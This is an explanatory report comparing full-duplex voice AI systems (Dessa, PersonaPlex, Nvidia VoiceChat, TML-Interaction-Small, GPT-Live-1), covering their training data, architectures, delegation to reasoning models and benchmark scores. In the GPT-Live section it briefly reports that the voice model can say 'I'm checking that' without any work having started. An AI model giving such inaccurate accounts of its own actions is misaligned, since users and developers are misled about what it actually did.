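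In the table below, "hundreds" means between 200 and 900. The two figures for the LLM are 2 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023, and 15 trillion, about what Meta used for Llama 3 a year later. Four tokens again count as three words, and an hour of conversation counts as 9,000 words.

| Text used to train the LLM | Words in that text | Hours of speech if Dessa had 900 times fewer | Hours of speech if Dessa had 200 times fewer |
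|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens | 1.5 trillion | 190,000 | 830,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 11 trillion | 1.4 million | 6.3 million |

On these assumptions, Dessa learned from between about 200,000 and 6 million hours of conversation. Some newer LLMs use more text than Llama 3, which would raise the high end. Even the low end is more than 90 times the 2,000 hours that Nguyen and colleagues used for dGSLM. The high end is close to the 7 million hours used for Moshi.

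A child who heard ten hours of talk every day would have heard about 18,000 hours by the age of five. Based on the estimate above, Dessa probably had at least ten times as much, although the child could also see what people were talking about.

Dessa's training data is much closer in size to an LLM's when measured in tokens rather than words. If a spoken word takes 15 to 30 times as many tokens as a written one, "hundreds of times fewer words" means only about 7 to 60 times fewer tokens, so Dessa's training data may have been large by every measure except word count.

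A model trained on fewer words doesn't necessarily learn more efficiently. An LLM trained on a few billion words can already write grammatical English, and developers add trillions more so that it learns law, chemistry and programming. Block acknowledges this when it jokes that LLMs also have to learn C++. A fair comparison would measure how many words each kind of model needs to reach the same level on the same test. On its page, Block lists this among the questions it hopes researchers will investigate.

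### Where the recordings came from

Block has not disclosed whose conversations it used, where it got them or whether the speakers agreed. The privacy notice on the Dessa page covers only information about website visitors.

The question matters more for Dessa than for most voice models because it learned only from real recordings. Züfle and colleagues observe that there is no large collection of high-quality conversations with a separate track for each speaker, so they used synthetic speech. Block might have used software to separate the voices in ordinary recordings, as Moshi's developers did, or assembled a private collection. Either way, hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings would involve a very large number of people.

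Roy and colleagues, citing privacy, replaced the real people's voices in their synthetic conversations with artificial ones for the released version of PersonaPlex. Block can't do this without giving up its claim to have used only human speech.

### Whether Dessa is the first

Block writes that Dessa is, "as far as we know", the first AI trained only on human speech that can hold a realistic live conversation. Each part of this description excludes some earlier model.

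dGSLM, which learned without text four years earlier, comes closest, but it could only continue recordings. Apple's much larger textless model also produced continuations rather than live conversation. Moshi could talk with people live in 2024, but it started from a text model.

The claim therefore seems to be correct for the best-known published models, and Züfle and colleagues' review supports it up to January 2026. A company or hobbyist might have built an earlier textless model without attracting attention, which is presumably why Block hedges. The word "realistic" also leaves some room for argument, since Block doesn't say how realistic an earlier model would have had to be.

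Being the first to combine these features is a narrower achievement than inventing any of them. Full-duplex conversation and training without text both existed by 2022. If the clips are representative, Block's contribution is making a textless model good enough to talk to, which had proved very difficult in the research above.

### PersonaPlex and conversations that nobody had

Block gave up the approach used in PersonaPlex, for which Roy and colleagues had two language models write 144,732 conversations, then used speech synthesis to turn them into 2,250 hours of audio. Most were customer service calls. For these, the models chose a type of business, then a situation such as a refund, and then wrote what both people said. In the rest, someone asked a friendly teacher questions.

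The training data for the released version of PersonaPlex includes real phone calls. Roy and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and write a description of each speaker, such as a teacher who lives in California and dislikes meetings. During training, PersonaPlex received the description first and then learned to talk like that person. A business can now write its own description, with the agent's name, the prices and the rules, and PersonaPlex will usually follow it.

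Roy, Raiman and colleagues report on the *NVIDIA PersonaPlex* project page that the model learned natural speech patterns from real phone calls and learned from synthetic conversations how to carry out tasks. They say current speech synthesis can't reliably reproduce the variety of real conversation. This partly supports Block, because it suggests that recordings of people contain something about conversation that synthetic speech lacks.

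But the real calls covered a limited range of subjects and gave the model little practice in following instructions. On a test of 350 customer service questions, Moshi averaged 1.75, while a version of PersonaPlex trained on a quarter of the synthetic data averaged 4.20. Training on the full set raised this to 4.48. A modest amount of well-chosen conversation can apparently teach a model to follow instructions fairly well.

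Block could try something similar by recording people as they play customer service agents, but that would be much slower and more expensive than having a language model write thousands of calls overnight. It might also work less well, because Moshi could already do more than chat before this training. When given the role of an astronaut with a failing reactor, PersonaPlex talked about the emergency with suitable vocabulary and urgency, although its new training data contained nothing similar. Roy and colleagues suspect that this ability comes from the text used to train Moshi's language model.

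### Knowledge, reasoning and tools

Block says Dessa "knows a surprising amount, considering every fact it has come from raw sound". It may, but finishing a film title is an easy test, since people often talk about films. Dessa has no published scores on knowledge or reasoning, so the best evidence comes from other voice systems. Nearly all of those use text somewhere, and they still do much worse than text models.

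*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested text and voice agents on 278 customer service tasks. The agents had to hold long conversations, follow company rules and make the right changes in company systems. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85% of the tasks. The full-duplex voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents.

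Even the best voice agent under realistic conditions completed less than half as many tasks as the text agent. Noise and accents explain part of the gap, but it was already large without them. Ray and colleagues attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent's own behaviour rather than to faults in the test, such as a simulated customer saying the wrong thing.

Speech explains only part of the gap. A voice agent has to reply within about a second, while a reasoning model in text can work through a problem first. The companies may also have used smaller models for voice for the sake of speed. Separating these causes would require testing the same language model with a text interface, a cascaded pipeline and a speech-to-speech interface, giving each the same time to answer. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* did match the language models, and it favoured pipelines for tasks that depend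 only on the words.

Newer voice agents still fail many such tasks. *DuplexWorld* (August 2026) places agents in six simulated settings and checks whether each one ends up in the right state. No system completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any setting on the first attempt. In a navigation setting where events continue while the agent is talking, the best result was 53.3%. The tasks differ from those in *τ-Voice*, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that voice agents have improved.

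Nvidia's VoiceChat is one attempt to close the gap. It is a full-duplex model with 11 billion parameters, most of them in a text LLM that the company had already trained. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (Nvidia, 2026) describes how the user's speech goes into the LLM as sound, the LLM predicts the words of the reply as text, and a speech decoder turns the words into a voice. The training data included about 550,000 hours of real and synthetic audio, along with large collections of text.

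The model can also use tools, which are programs such as a clinic's booking system. It writes the command on a separate output channel while saying something like "one moment, please". Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Voicechat* (2026), which documents a version from March, mentions no such channel. Nvidia calls the July version the first open full-duplex model that can use tools.

VoiceChat still uses tools rather badly. In a test with recordings of people speaking naturally, it chose the right tool 82.5% of the time but filled in the details correctly only 44.2% of the time. At a clinic, it might correctly open the booking system and then enter the wrong day. It completed 33% of the tasks on the first attempt. In another test, it scored 58.5% on simple commands and 27.5% when it had to choose among several tools and use more than one at once. Nvidia recommends giving it no more than five tools. The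 user can't interrupt it while it is using one.

On Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, the differences among open full-duplex models are large.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| VoiceChat | 37.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | 33.4% |
| PersonaPlex | 19.1% |
| Moshi | 4.4% |

All four systems contain a text model, so having one doesn't guarantee good reasoning. PersonaPlex and Moshi share most of their earlier training, which suggests that Moshi's score partly reflects a lack of training in answering questions. VoiceChat's score is based on its text output, so it excludes any mistakes in turning the answer into speech.

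VoiceChat also loses some of its LLM's abilities. Nvidia warns that it may have less knowledge, follow instructions less well and be less safe than the text model inside it, because the company had to balance these abilities against natural conversation. It may not reliably remember anything said more than two minutes ago. The March version scored slightly higher than the July version on a general test of voice assistants (58.1 compared with 55.1), but the July version interrupted people much less often when they paused.

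A textless model starts without the knowledge that VoiceChat's developers were trying to preserve. It could still learn a good deal from recordings, since people discuss history, medicine and science. Podcasts and lectures would contain more facts than phone calls, but Block says it trained Dessa on conversation. A model also needs many mentions of a fact to learn it reliably, and dates, dosages and the names of obscure places come up much less often in speech than in writing.

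Tools present a more basic difficulty, because a booking system needs a written command with a name, a day and a time, and Dessa produces only sound. A speech recogniser could transcribe Dessa saying "I'll put you down for Thursday", and the transcript could be turned into a booking. The patient's tone would still reach the model that replies, so this would avoid Block's main complaint about pipelines. But every action would depend on a transcript, and if Dessa said the wrong day, the system would book the wrong day.

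## Thinking Machines Lab's interaction models

A developer can remove the turn detector and still keep text. Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in early 2025, did this with TML-Interaction-Small. It announced the model as a research preview in May 2026, in a post titled *Interaction Models*. The model takes in sound, video and text continuously, and can speak and write at the same time. It has 276 billion parameters but uses only about 12 billion for each token, which helps a model of this size keep up with a conversation.

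### A complaint about turn detectors

Thinking Machines objects that most AI models "bolt on interactivity with a harness". A harness is a set of separate components, such as a turn detector, that makes a turn-based model seem to respond in real time. These components are far less intelligent than the model, yet they control when it runs.

A harness also rules out some requests. A user might ask the model to interrupt whenever they say something wrong, but the model cannot do this if the harness runs it only after the user stops talking. A programmer might ask for a warning when a bug appears on the screen, but most harnesses react only to sound, so the bug would not trigger a warning.

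The company expects the problem to grow. It cites "the bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that improve with more computing eventually outperform hand-designed parts of AI systems. If timing is part of the model, a larger model should be better at timing as well as at reasoning. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the company has published scores for only one size of interaction model.

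A rival explanation for good timing is the training data. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared published models and found that some with very similar designs differed in whether they could handle backchannels. It attributes the difference mainly to the conversations in their training data. On that view, making a model larger won't teach it a behaviour that its data rarely contains.

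Block and Thinking Machines make the same complaint about timing, but Thinking Machines does not object to text. Its closest remark to an objection is "Text can wait, but a live conversation cannot", which explains why its engineers designed the model around sound and video first.

### One micro-turn

TML-Interaction-Small divides time into micro-turns. In each one, it processes 200 milliseconds of input and generates 200 milliseconds of output.

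The input can include any combination of sound, video and text. For sound, the system measures the loudness of each frequency band and rounds it to one of a small number of levels. A thin layer of the network then converts these levels into the kind of numbers the main network uses. The system cuts video images into 40-by-40-pixel squares, and a small network processes each square. Text goes in as ordinary tokens.

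The main network combines all of this with the conversation so far, then predicts text and sound. A small component called a flow head produces the sound by gradually turning random noise into the frequency pattern of speech.

Thinking Machines did not use a large encoder such as Whisper's, so more of the speaker's tone may reach the main network. The announcement includes no test of whether the model responds to emotion.

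People hear the two sides of the conversation at once, but the model processes them as a single sequence:

input 1, output 1, input 2, output 2, input 3, output 3, …

The model therefore has the latest 200 milliseconds of the user's speech in its history when it generates each piece of output. The clinic patient's one-second pause after "Thursday" lasts five micro-turns. If the patient gasps during the model's reply, the next piece of input includes the gasp, and the model can stop speaking in the output that follows.

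The length of a micro-turn limits how quickly this can happen. A gasp at the start of a micro-turn reaches the model 200 milliseconds later, and the average delay for a sound is 100 milliseconds. Moshi's 80-millisecond frames shorten the delay but leave less time for computing. A model of this size would have more trouble finishing its calculations 12.5 times a second than five times a second.

Existing software adds some overhead each time new input arrives, so handling input even five times a second was difficult. The company's engineers therefore kept each conversation in the graphics processor's memory and appended the new input to it. They contributed a version of this method to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

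### Training from scratch, with text

Thinking Machines says it trained the model from scratch, as Block says it did with Dessa, but it kept text as both an input and an output. It trained the main network together with the components that handle sound and images, so it didn't need someone else's speech encoder.

*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed its training data. The model followed written instructions correctly 89.7% of the time on a standard test, so it almost certainly learned from a great deal of text. To teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and sound natural doing so, the company generated some of its spoken training data with a speech synthesiser.

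### Handing work to a background model

TML-Interaction-Small has to respond every 200 milliseconds, which leaves no time for extended reasoning. It therefore delegates difficult questions, web searches and other tool use to a background model while it continues the conversation.

Suppose the patient mentions a blood thinner at the start of the call and asks several minutes later whether ibuprofen is safe. A system that delegated only the question "Is ibuprofen safe?" could easily get a dangerous answer. TML-Interaction-Small sends the whole conversation, so the background model also receives the mention of the blood thinner. While the background model works, the patient can ask about parking or add that they have a stomach ulcer.

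The background model sends results as it produces them. The interaction model is supposed to bring them up at a suitable moment, so if the patient is halfway through a sentence about parking, it can respond to that first.

Delegating to the background model greatly improves TML-Interaction-Small's reasoning. On Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, it scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model. Nvidia's VoiceChat scored 37.0%. The 75.7% score shows that a full-duplex model can reason fairly well without help. TML-Interaction-Small is also about 25 times the size of VoiceChat.

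Thinking Machines hasn't said whether the background model receives the user's voice or only the words. If it receives only words, the user's tone can still affect how the interaction model phrases the answer, but not the reasoning behind it.

Other developers have divided the work in similar ways. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Zhao, 2026) presents Gander, an open model with a fast part called the Cerebellum and a slow part called the Brain. The company Vocal Bridge connects an existing voice model to a separate reasoning model. According to *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, this works with any pair of models and needs no training, but the result is still turn-based.

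### What Full-Duplex-Bench measures

Thinking Machines calls its main timing test "FD-bench", which is confusing because two unrelated benchmarks have similar names. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates test conversations, and reports using it to simulate 293 of them with 1,200 interruptions. Full-Duplex-Bench, by Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues, is a series with versions 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Lu and colleagues warn that scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

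Thinking Machines reports results for versions 1, 1.5 and 3 of Full-Duplex-Bench, the series that Roy and colleagues used to test PersonaPlex. The four situations it lists for version 1.5 identify the series, since they are exactly those in Lin's benchmark.

Version 1, which Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, measures delay with 119 turns from recorded video calls, chosen because the other person had answered within 0.4 seconds. The test plays each turn to the model, followed by five seconds of silence, and measures the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the model's. The average includes only the turns that the model answers, and a separate score shows how many turns it answers.

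*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic speech to create 499 cases in which the recorded user's voice or another sound overlaps with the model's speech.

| What happens while the model is talking | Number of recordings | Right reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts with a new request | 200 | Stop quickly and respond to the request |
| The user says something like "uh-huh" | 99 | Carry on |
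| The user turns away to speak to someone else | 100 | Carry on |
| Someone else talks in the background | 100 | Carry on |

GPT-4o reads a transcript of what the model said next and classifies the reaction. The test also measures two times:

stop latency = time the model stops − time the user starts

response latency = time the model starts again − time the user finishes

A short stop latency is good only when the user interrupts, because in the other three situations the model should keep talking.

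*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can use tools when people pause, make false starts or correct themselves, for example by asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. The test uses recordings of 12 people making 100 requests. A system passes only if it uses exactly the right tools and enters every detail correctly.

These tests are useful but rather shallow. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *DuplexAct* that existing benchmarks mostly measure whether a behaviour occurs rather than whether it succeeds. In version 1, for example, a model can earn credit for saying "mhmm" at the right moment even if its next sentence shows that it misunderstood the user. Lu and colleagues warn that a model that alternates between pieces of input and output, as TML-Interaction-Small does, might stop promptly when interrupted without making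 real use of what the user is saying. No public benchmark they reviewed can detect this.

### The May 2026 scores

Thinking Machines compared its model with four others, two of them at both low and high reasoning settings. Delays are in seconds and the other scores are out of 100. Figures marked with an asterisk include the background model.

| System | Delay (version 1) | Overlaps (version 1.5) | Tool tasks passed (version 3) | Audio MultiChallenge | Big Bench Audio | Questions about live video |
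|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 | 77.8 | 68.0* | 43.4 | 75.7 / 96.5* | 54.0 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, low | 1.18 | 46.8 | 52.0 | 37.6 | 71.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 1.63 | 47.8 | 58.0 | 48.5 | 96.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 34.7 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, low | 0.57 | 54.3 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 71.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 0.94 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 36.1 | 96.6 | 56.1 |
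| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 2.14 | 39.0 | 50.0 | – | 73.0 | 59.0 |

TML-Interaction-Small had the shortest delay and did best on overlaps and tool tasks. It came second on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests reasoning and instruction following over several turns of spoken conversation. Without its background model, it did worse on Big Bench Audio than the older GPT-Realtime-1.5. It also came sixth of seven on questions about live video, although it was designed for video. It scored 89.7% on the written-instructions test, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored 95.2% at its high setting.

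All the rivals in the table were turn-based in that they relied on a turn detector. Benchmarks often classify such systems as full-duplex because users can interrupt them. Thinking Machines named several models that work without a turn detector, including Moshi, PersonaPlex and VoiceChat, but left them out of the table, describing them as smaller models that focus on speed.

Including Moshi and PersonaPlex would have changed the ranking for delay, since both answered in under 0.3 seconds in Roy and colleagues' tests. But both often cut in while the user paused. Version 1 tests for this fault, but Thinking Machines published no score on that test, so its figures don't show whether TML-Interaction-Small would let the patient finish after "Thursday".

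Version 1's delay measure can also favour a model that speaks too soon. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that a reply which begins before the user has finished counts as a delay of zero. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *InteractionBench* that measurements of a company's hosted system also include the time sound takes to travel to and from its servers. Thinking Machines doesn't say how it handled this network delay. If it ran its own model nearby and reached the others over the internet, that could explain some of its lead, particularly its 0.17-second lead over Gemini.

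The score of 77.8 for overlaps is hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues don't combine the four situations into one score, and Thinking Machines doesn't explain how it did so. If Thinking Machines averaged the share of right reactions in each situation, a system that ignored every overlap and kept talking would score 75, because continuing to talk is right in three of the four.

Amazon's Nova Sonic came close to doing this in the original tests of version 1.5. It responded to only 24% of interruptions, but carried on 98%, 90% and 98% of the time in the other three situations. The average is 77.5%, almost the same as Thinking Machines' score. TML-Interaction-Small may well handle interruptions much better, since the company says it did well in all four situations, but the announcement gives only the average.

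The lead on tool tasks is easier to interpret, although the test has only 100 recordings. Lin and colleagues had found pass rates of 60% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 54% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, five or six points higher than Thinking Machines found for the same models. TML-Interaction-Small's 68% is still the best result, but by these figures it leads GPT-Realtime-1.5 by only eight tasks.

Several full-duplex models have appeared since May, including OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 in July. On 25 November the InternLM team, supported by Shanghai AI Laboratory, released the open model Sage-Interaction. According to 杨 (2026), in *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction*, the team reports a score of 80.73 on version 1.5, slightly above Thinking Machines' score, but a delay of 1.29 seconds on version 1. Sage-Interaction has only 9 billion parameters, so a high score on overlaps evidently does not require a very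 large model.

### Speaking on time and on cue

Thinking Machines argues that existing benchmarks miss much of what its model can do, so it built two tests. In TimeSpeak, the model has to speak at times the user specifies. For example, a user might ask for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds, and the model has to keep speaking without further prompts. In CueSpeak, the model has to respond to something while the user is still talking. A language learner might ask it to supply the right word whenever they slip into another language.

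An LLM grades the answers, and a response counts only if both its meaning and its timing are right. URIBurner's *Interaction Models*, a summary of the announcement, lists these scores:

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2, low |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSpeak | 64.7 | 4.3 |
| CueSpeak | 81.7 | 2.9 |

The gaps are so large mainly because of the choice of task. A turn-based system normally speaks only after the user has taken a turn, so it can't give a reminder every four seconds however well it understands the request. The scores show that TML-Interaction-Small can do something useful that GPT-Realtime-2 can't, but a comparison with another full-duplex model would better measure how well it does this.

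A later benchmark by He and colleagues suggests that such tasks are difficult even for full-duplex models. One test requires a system to correct a grammatical mistake while the user is still speaking, between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the wrong word. None of the seven systems tested managed this, though the time limit is very strict. TML-Interaction-Small was not among them, and its 200-millisecond micro-turns might often make it miss the limit too.

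The company also tested whether the model could speak up about something it saw. When asked to count repetitions of an exercise aloud, it scored 35.4, compared with 1.3 for GPT-Realtime-2. The count only had to be within one of the right number, so the model still failed about two-thirds of the time. When it had to answer questions as soon as a video revealed the answer, it scored 33.5, while a model that said nothing would have scored 25.0.

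### Limits and availability

Thinking Machines says the model handles short and medium sessions well, but very long ones still need careful management because continuous sound and video accumulate quickly. A half-hour conversation contains 9,000 micro-turns, each with input and output that the model must track. The company does not give a maximum session length.

The model also needs a good internet connection. A written chat can tolerate a delay of half a second, but in a spoken conversation the same delay holds up two or three micro-turns. Dessa would avoid this problem if it runs on a laptop, as Block says. TML-Interaction-Small is too big to do so. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 138 gigabytes, more than the memory of any MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip.

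The company argues that timing will improve with model size, but its larger models are still too slow for live conversation, so they can't yet provide evidence for this.

In May, Thinking Machines planned to open a limited research preview within months and release the model more widely later in 2026. The company does not appear to have made a general release by early December. In July, it published the weights of a different model. The announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), still described the interaction system as something the company had "previewed".

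A smaller version of that model is easy to mistake for TML-Interaction-Small because both have 276 billion parameters and use 12 billion at a time. vLLM's *Inkling Small*, a guide to running the smaller version, lists it as part of the Inkling family. The release of this smaller version did not make the interaction model available.

Thinking Machines Lab has acknowledged the need for outside testing. Its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered grants of $100,000 for research on real-time interaction, including independent evaluations. But all the scores published so far for TML-Interaction-Small come from the company. He and colleagues tested seven systems and Dong and colleagues tested 14, but neither study included the model.

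## OpenAI's GPT-Live-1

Like TML-Interaction-Small, GPT-Live-1 is a full-duplex model that handles the conversation and delegates hard questions to a slower model. Unlike Thinking Machines' model, it is already in wide use. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026 and said then that more than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

OpenAI made a large part of Block's argument three months before Block did, when its launch post criticised cascaded pipelines. In August, Uberti and Malkani added that such pipelines "ignored cues such as tone and pacing", which is very close to Block's complaint about text. But OpenAI chose a different solution, building a voice model that takes in sound directly and keeping text models for the harder reasoning.

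### Three generations of ChatGPT voice

| System | Design | What OpenAI removed | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT Voice | Speech recogniser, text model and synthesiser in a row | – | Tone was lost and each step added delay |
| Advanced Voice Mode | One model for sound in and sound out | The transcript between the user and the answering model | A turn detector that relied on silence |
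| GPT-Live | A full-duplex voice model with a reasoning model behind it | The turn detector | The reasoning model may not receive the user's tone |

Advanced Voice Mode also had to do all its thinking in the model that talked, at the speed of conversation. Like the original system, GPT-Live uses a separate model for thinking, but the user no longer has to wait for it before hearing anything.

This separation lets OpenAI improve the reasoning without retraining the voice. At launch, the reasoning model was GPT-5.5. On 23 September, OpenAI made its three GPT-6 models available to do the reasoning for ChatGPT Voice, according to *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer GPT-Live voice model by early December.

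### From the microphone to the reply

When someone taps the Voice button in ChatGPT, the app connects to a server using WebRTC, a common standard for live sound and video. WebRTC normally needs six round trips across the network before sound can flow, which would take 0.6 seconds at 100 milliseconds each. Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI cut the six trips to one. The app can also agree on the connection's settings in advance, so that a single packet is enough to start the session.

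The user's speech streams to the voice model in short frames, with no turn detector in between, and the model streams speech back. Many times a second, the model can start talking, stay silent, interrupt or call another model for help.

A turn-based system can tolerate a recording that arrives slightly late, but in a full-duplex system a late frame can cause an audible gap. WebRTC can hide small delays by stretching the sound and then playing it slightly faster to catch up. OpenAI's engineers also rewrote the software that handles the frames. By their measure of smoothness, 95% of deliveries then met a standard that half had met before.

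If a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, the voice model produces a special marker to request help, and the server passes the task to the reasoning model. This work runs on a separate path from the audio, so the conversation continues even if a search is slow.

The model can also talk about doing the work without starting it. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has begun. An application therefore has to track the task's status rather than rely on what the model says.

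OpenAI first tested this system by sending a growing share of real voice sessions to both Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live, while users heard only Advanced Voice Mode. The test showed that ordinary processors and network connections can be limits as well as graphics processors, because each open session sends frames continuously. The distance between the user and the server also mattered more than the engineers had expected.

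### Preparing the reasoning model

The voice model can keep a conversation going for a few seconds while it waits for an answer, but a long wait would still be awkward. When Lin and colleagues tested six earlier systems on spoken requests that required tools, the delay was 4.25 seconds for the fastest system and 10.12 seconds for a cascaded pipeline.

OpenAI's server therefore opens a session with the reasoning model at the start of the conversation and has it process the instructions and initial context, a step called prefilling. When the user first asks a hard question, the model has only the new material to process.

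The session stays open for the rest of the conversation, and later requests normally go to the same place, which lets the system reuse much of the earlier processing. OpenAI also shortened the wait by adjusting how long the model reasons, how much it writes and how often it goes back and forth with its tools.

### Switching models during a conversation

Long conversations create two further problems. OpenAI runs many copies of the voice model and starts or stops them as demand changes, so a copy may have to shut down during a call. The conversation may also outgrow the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives a default window of 128,000 tokens, including audio tokens.

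The server solves both problems by starting a second copy of the model. It gives this copy the current context, runs both copies in parallel and switches over when the second is ready, so the user should hear no break.

If the context window is filling up, the server also has to shorten the conversation. The model then has to reprocess the shortened version, which takes time. The server does this on the replacement copy while the original keeps talking.

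This switch happens once the conversation has used more than 90% of the window, or about 115,000 tokens. The new copy receives the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones.

OpenAI does not specify whether this history includes sound. A developer can supply the same amount of history at the start of a session, but only as text, so the replacement may well receive text too. As text, 8,192 tokens would cover about 40 minutes of continuous speech, but the replacement would have no direct record of how the user had sounded before the switch. It would have no indication that the user had been close to tears unless someone had said so or the summary mentioned it.

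### Where text remains

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Live-1's internal design, so outsiders can't tell whether the model, like Moshi, predicts text while generating speech, but the system around the model certainly uses text.

Developers using GPT-Live-1 through OpenAI's API receive a running transcript of both speakers. It arrives in fragments, such as "I'd like" followed by "to change my booking", each with approximate start and end times. Both speakers' transcripts can grow at once, and the fragments don't mark where a turn ends. The model also supports turn detection for applications that need those boundaries, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

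ChatGPT needs boundaries between messages because its chat window shows them separately and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still work in turns. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server reconstructs the messages from partial transcripts and timing. It keeps the newest message provisional, since later speech may change the words or who seems to have said them. Once someone has been speaking for long enough, the server finalises the message.

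An "mm hmm" from ChatGPT while the user is talking usually doesn't become a separate message, but a longer interjection often does. Like a turn detector, the server can still place a message boundary too early or too late, but here the mistake makes the transcript messy or delayed instead of causing an interruption.

Text has a more important role in delegation. A developer can pair GPT-Live-1 with a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, or with a model from another company. When the developer's application runs that model, the application sends results back as text in pieces of up to 500 tokens, and the voice model rephrases them. The voice model can't process images, so they go to the background model, which describes the relevant parts in text.

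A delegated question can therefore follow much the same route as in a cascaded pipeline, but the model that speaks the answer has also received the user's voice.

### A sad user with a hard question

Suppose a user asks, "How does a life insurance payout work?" Someone comparing policies needs a general explanation. A woman who asks the same question in a breaking voice because her husband died yesterday may need to know whom to call first and which documents to find.

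The voice model receives her voice and can adjust its tone. OpenAI suggests instructing it to acknowledge a user's frustration briefly and then focus on the next helpful step. A developer could add a similar instruction about grief. If the voice model recognises that she is upset, it can say something kind while the reasoning model works on the answer.

The information the reasoning model receives depends on how the developer has set up delegation. Under client delegation, the developer's application runs the reasoning model. OpenAI's documentation shows that the application receives a notification with an identifier and a time, but not the question. The application has to prepare the request from the transcript and its own records. If it sends only the transcript of her question, the reasoning model gets seven words that could equally have come from someone comparing policies.

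Under Responses delegation, OpenAI's service runs the reasoning model and supplies it with "conversation context". The documentation doesn't specify the form of this context. It could include a note about the user's tone, but OpenAI doesn't mention one. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* says that "delegation does not automatically send audio to your backend". The backend is the model or service that does the delegated work.

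OpenAI has given less detail about delegation within ChatGPT. *One model talks, another one thinks* reports that the voice and reasoning models share the conversation's context, but it is unclear whether that context includes any of the user's tone.

The grieving woman might therefore get a general explanation in a gentle voice. The voice model could prevent this by first asking whether someone has died, because her answer would appear in the transcript and the reasoning model could use it. OpenAI's instructions allow a brief clarification before delegation, but the voice model would have to treat her tone as a reason to ask. Mangla found that leading voice systems often recognised distress and still carried on with the routine task.

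A developer can also pass on information taken directly from the sound. OpenAI describes a way to do this for detecting answering machines, since the timing of a greeting or a beep can matter more than the words. The application sends a copy of the call to a second model, which takes in audio and returns what it detects. A similar arrangement could detect that a caller sounds upset, though the developer would have to pay for the second model and test its reliability.

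OpenAI suggests a simpler way to detect frustration, which is to look in the transcript for wording that suggests it. This may work for a customer who complains about having already called three times, but it would miss the woman asking about life insurance, because only her voice reveals that anything is wrong.

### What the tests show

OpenAI ran all but one of the published tests of GPT-Live-1, and a customer ran the other. The July scores come from *One model talks, another one thinks*, and The Decoder gives the same preference figure.

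| Test | Result for GPT-Live-1 | Compared with | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference after conversations of 5 to 10 minutes | Preferred 75.7% of the time | Advanced Voice Mode | OpenAI |
| GPQA, expert-level science questions | 84.2% | Advanced Voice Mode: 45.3% | OpenAI |
| BrowseComp, difficult web searches | 75.2% | Advanced Voice Mode: 0.7% | OpenAI |
| Full-Duplex-Bench | 30 percentage points higher | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | OpenAI |
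| Tau3, customer service tasks | First place | Other voice agents | OpenAI |
| Interruptions by a language tutor | Almost 80% fewer | Earlier turn-based systems | Speak, a language-learning company |

GPT-Live-1 clearly won the preference comparison, by about three to one. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from full-duplex design, because OpenAI also changed the voices and the reasoning model. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini won 69.2% of its comparisons with its own predecessor, so users of the free version probably got most of the benefit.

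The scores for science questions and web searches mainly show that delegation works, because GPT-Live-1 achieved them at its high setting with GPT-5.5 Thinking in the background. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. Thinking Machines reported its model's reasoning score with and without help, which makes it easier to tell what the voice model can do alone.

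OpenAI's summary says GPT-Live-1 gained 30 points on Full-Duplex-Bench over GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of the company's earlier voice models for developers, but doesn't specify which version of the benchmark was used. Thinking Machines had given GPT-Realtime-2 a score of about 47 for handling overlapping speech. If the gain refers to that test, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores the same as GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Live-1 would score about 77, level with TML-Interaction-Small's 77.8. Either assumption could be wrong, so the two companies' claims don't establish which model has better timing.

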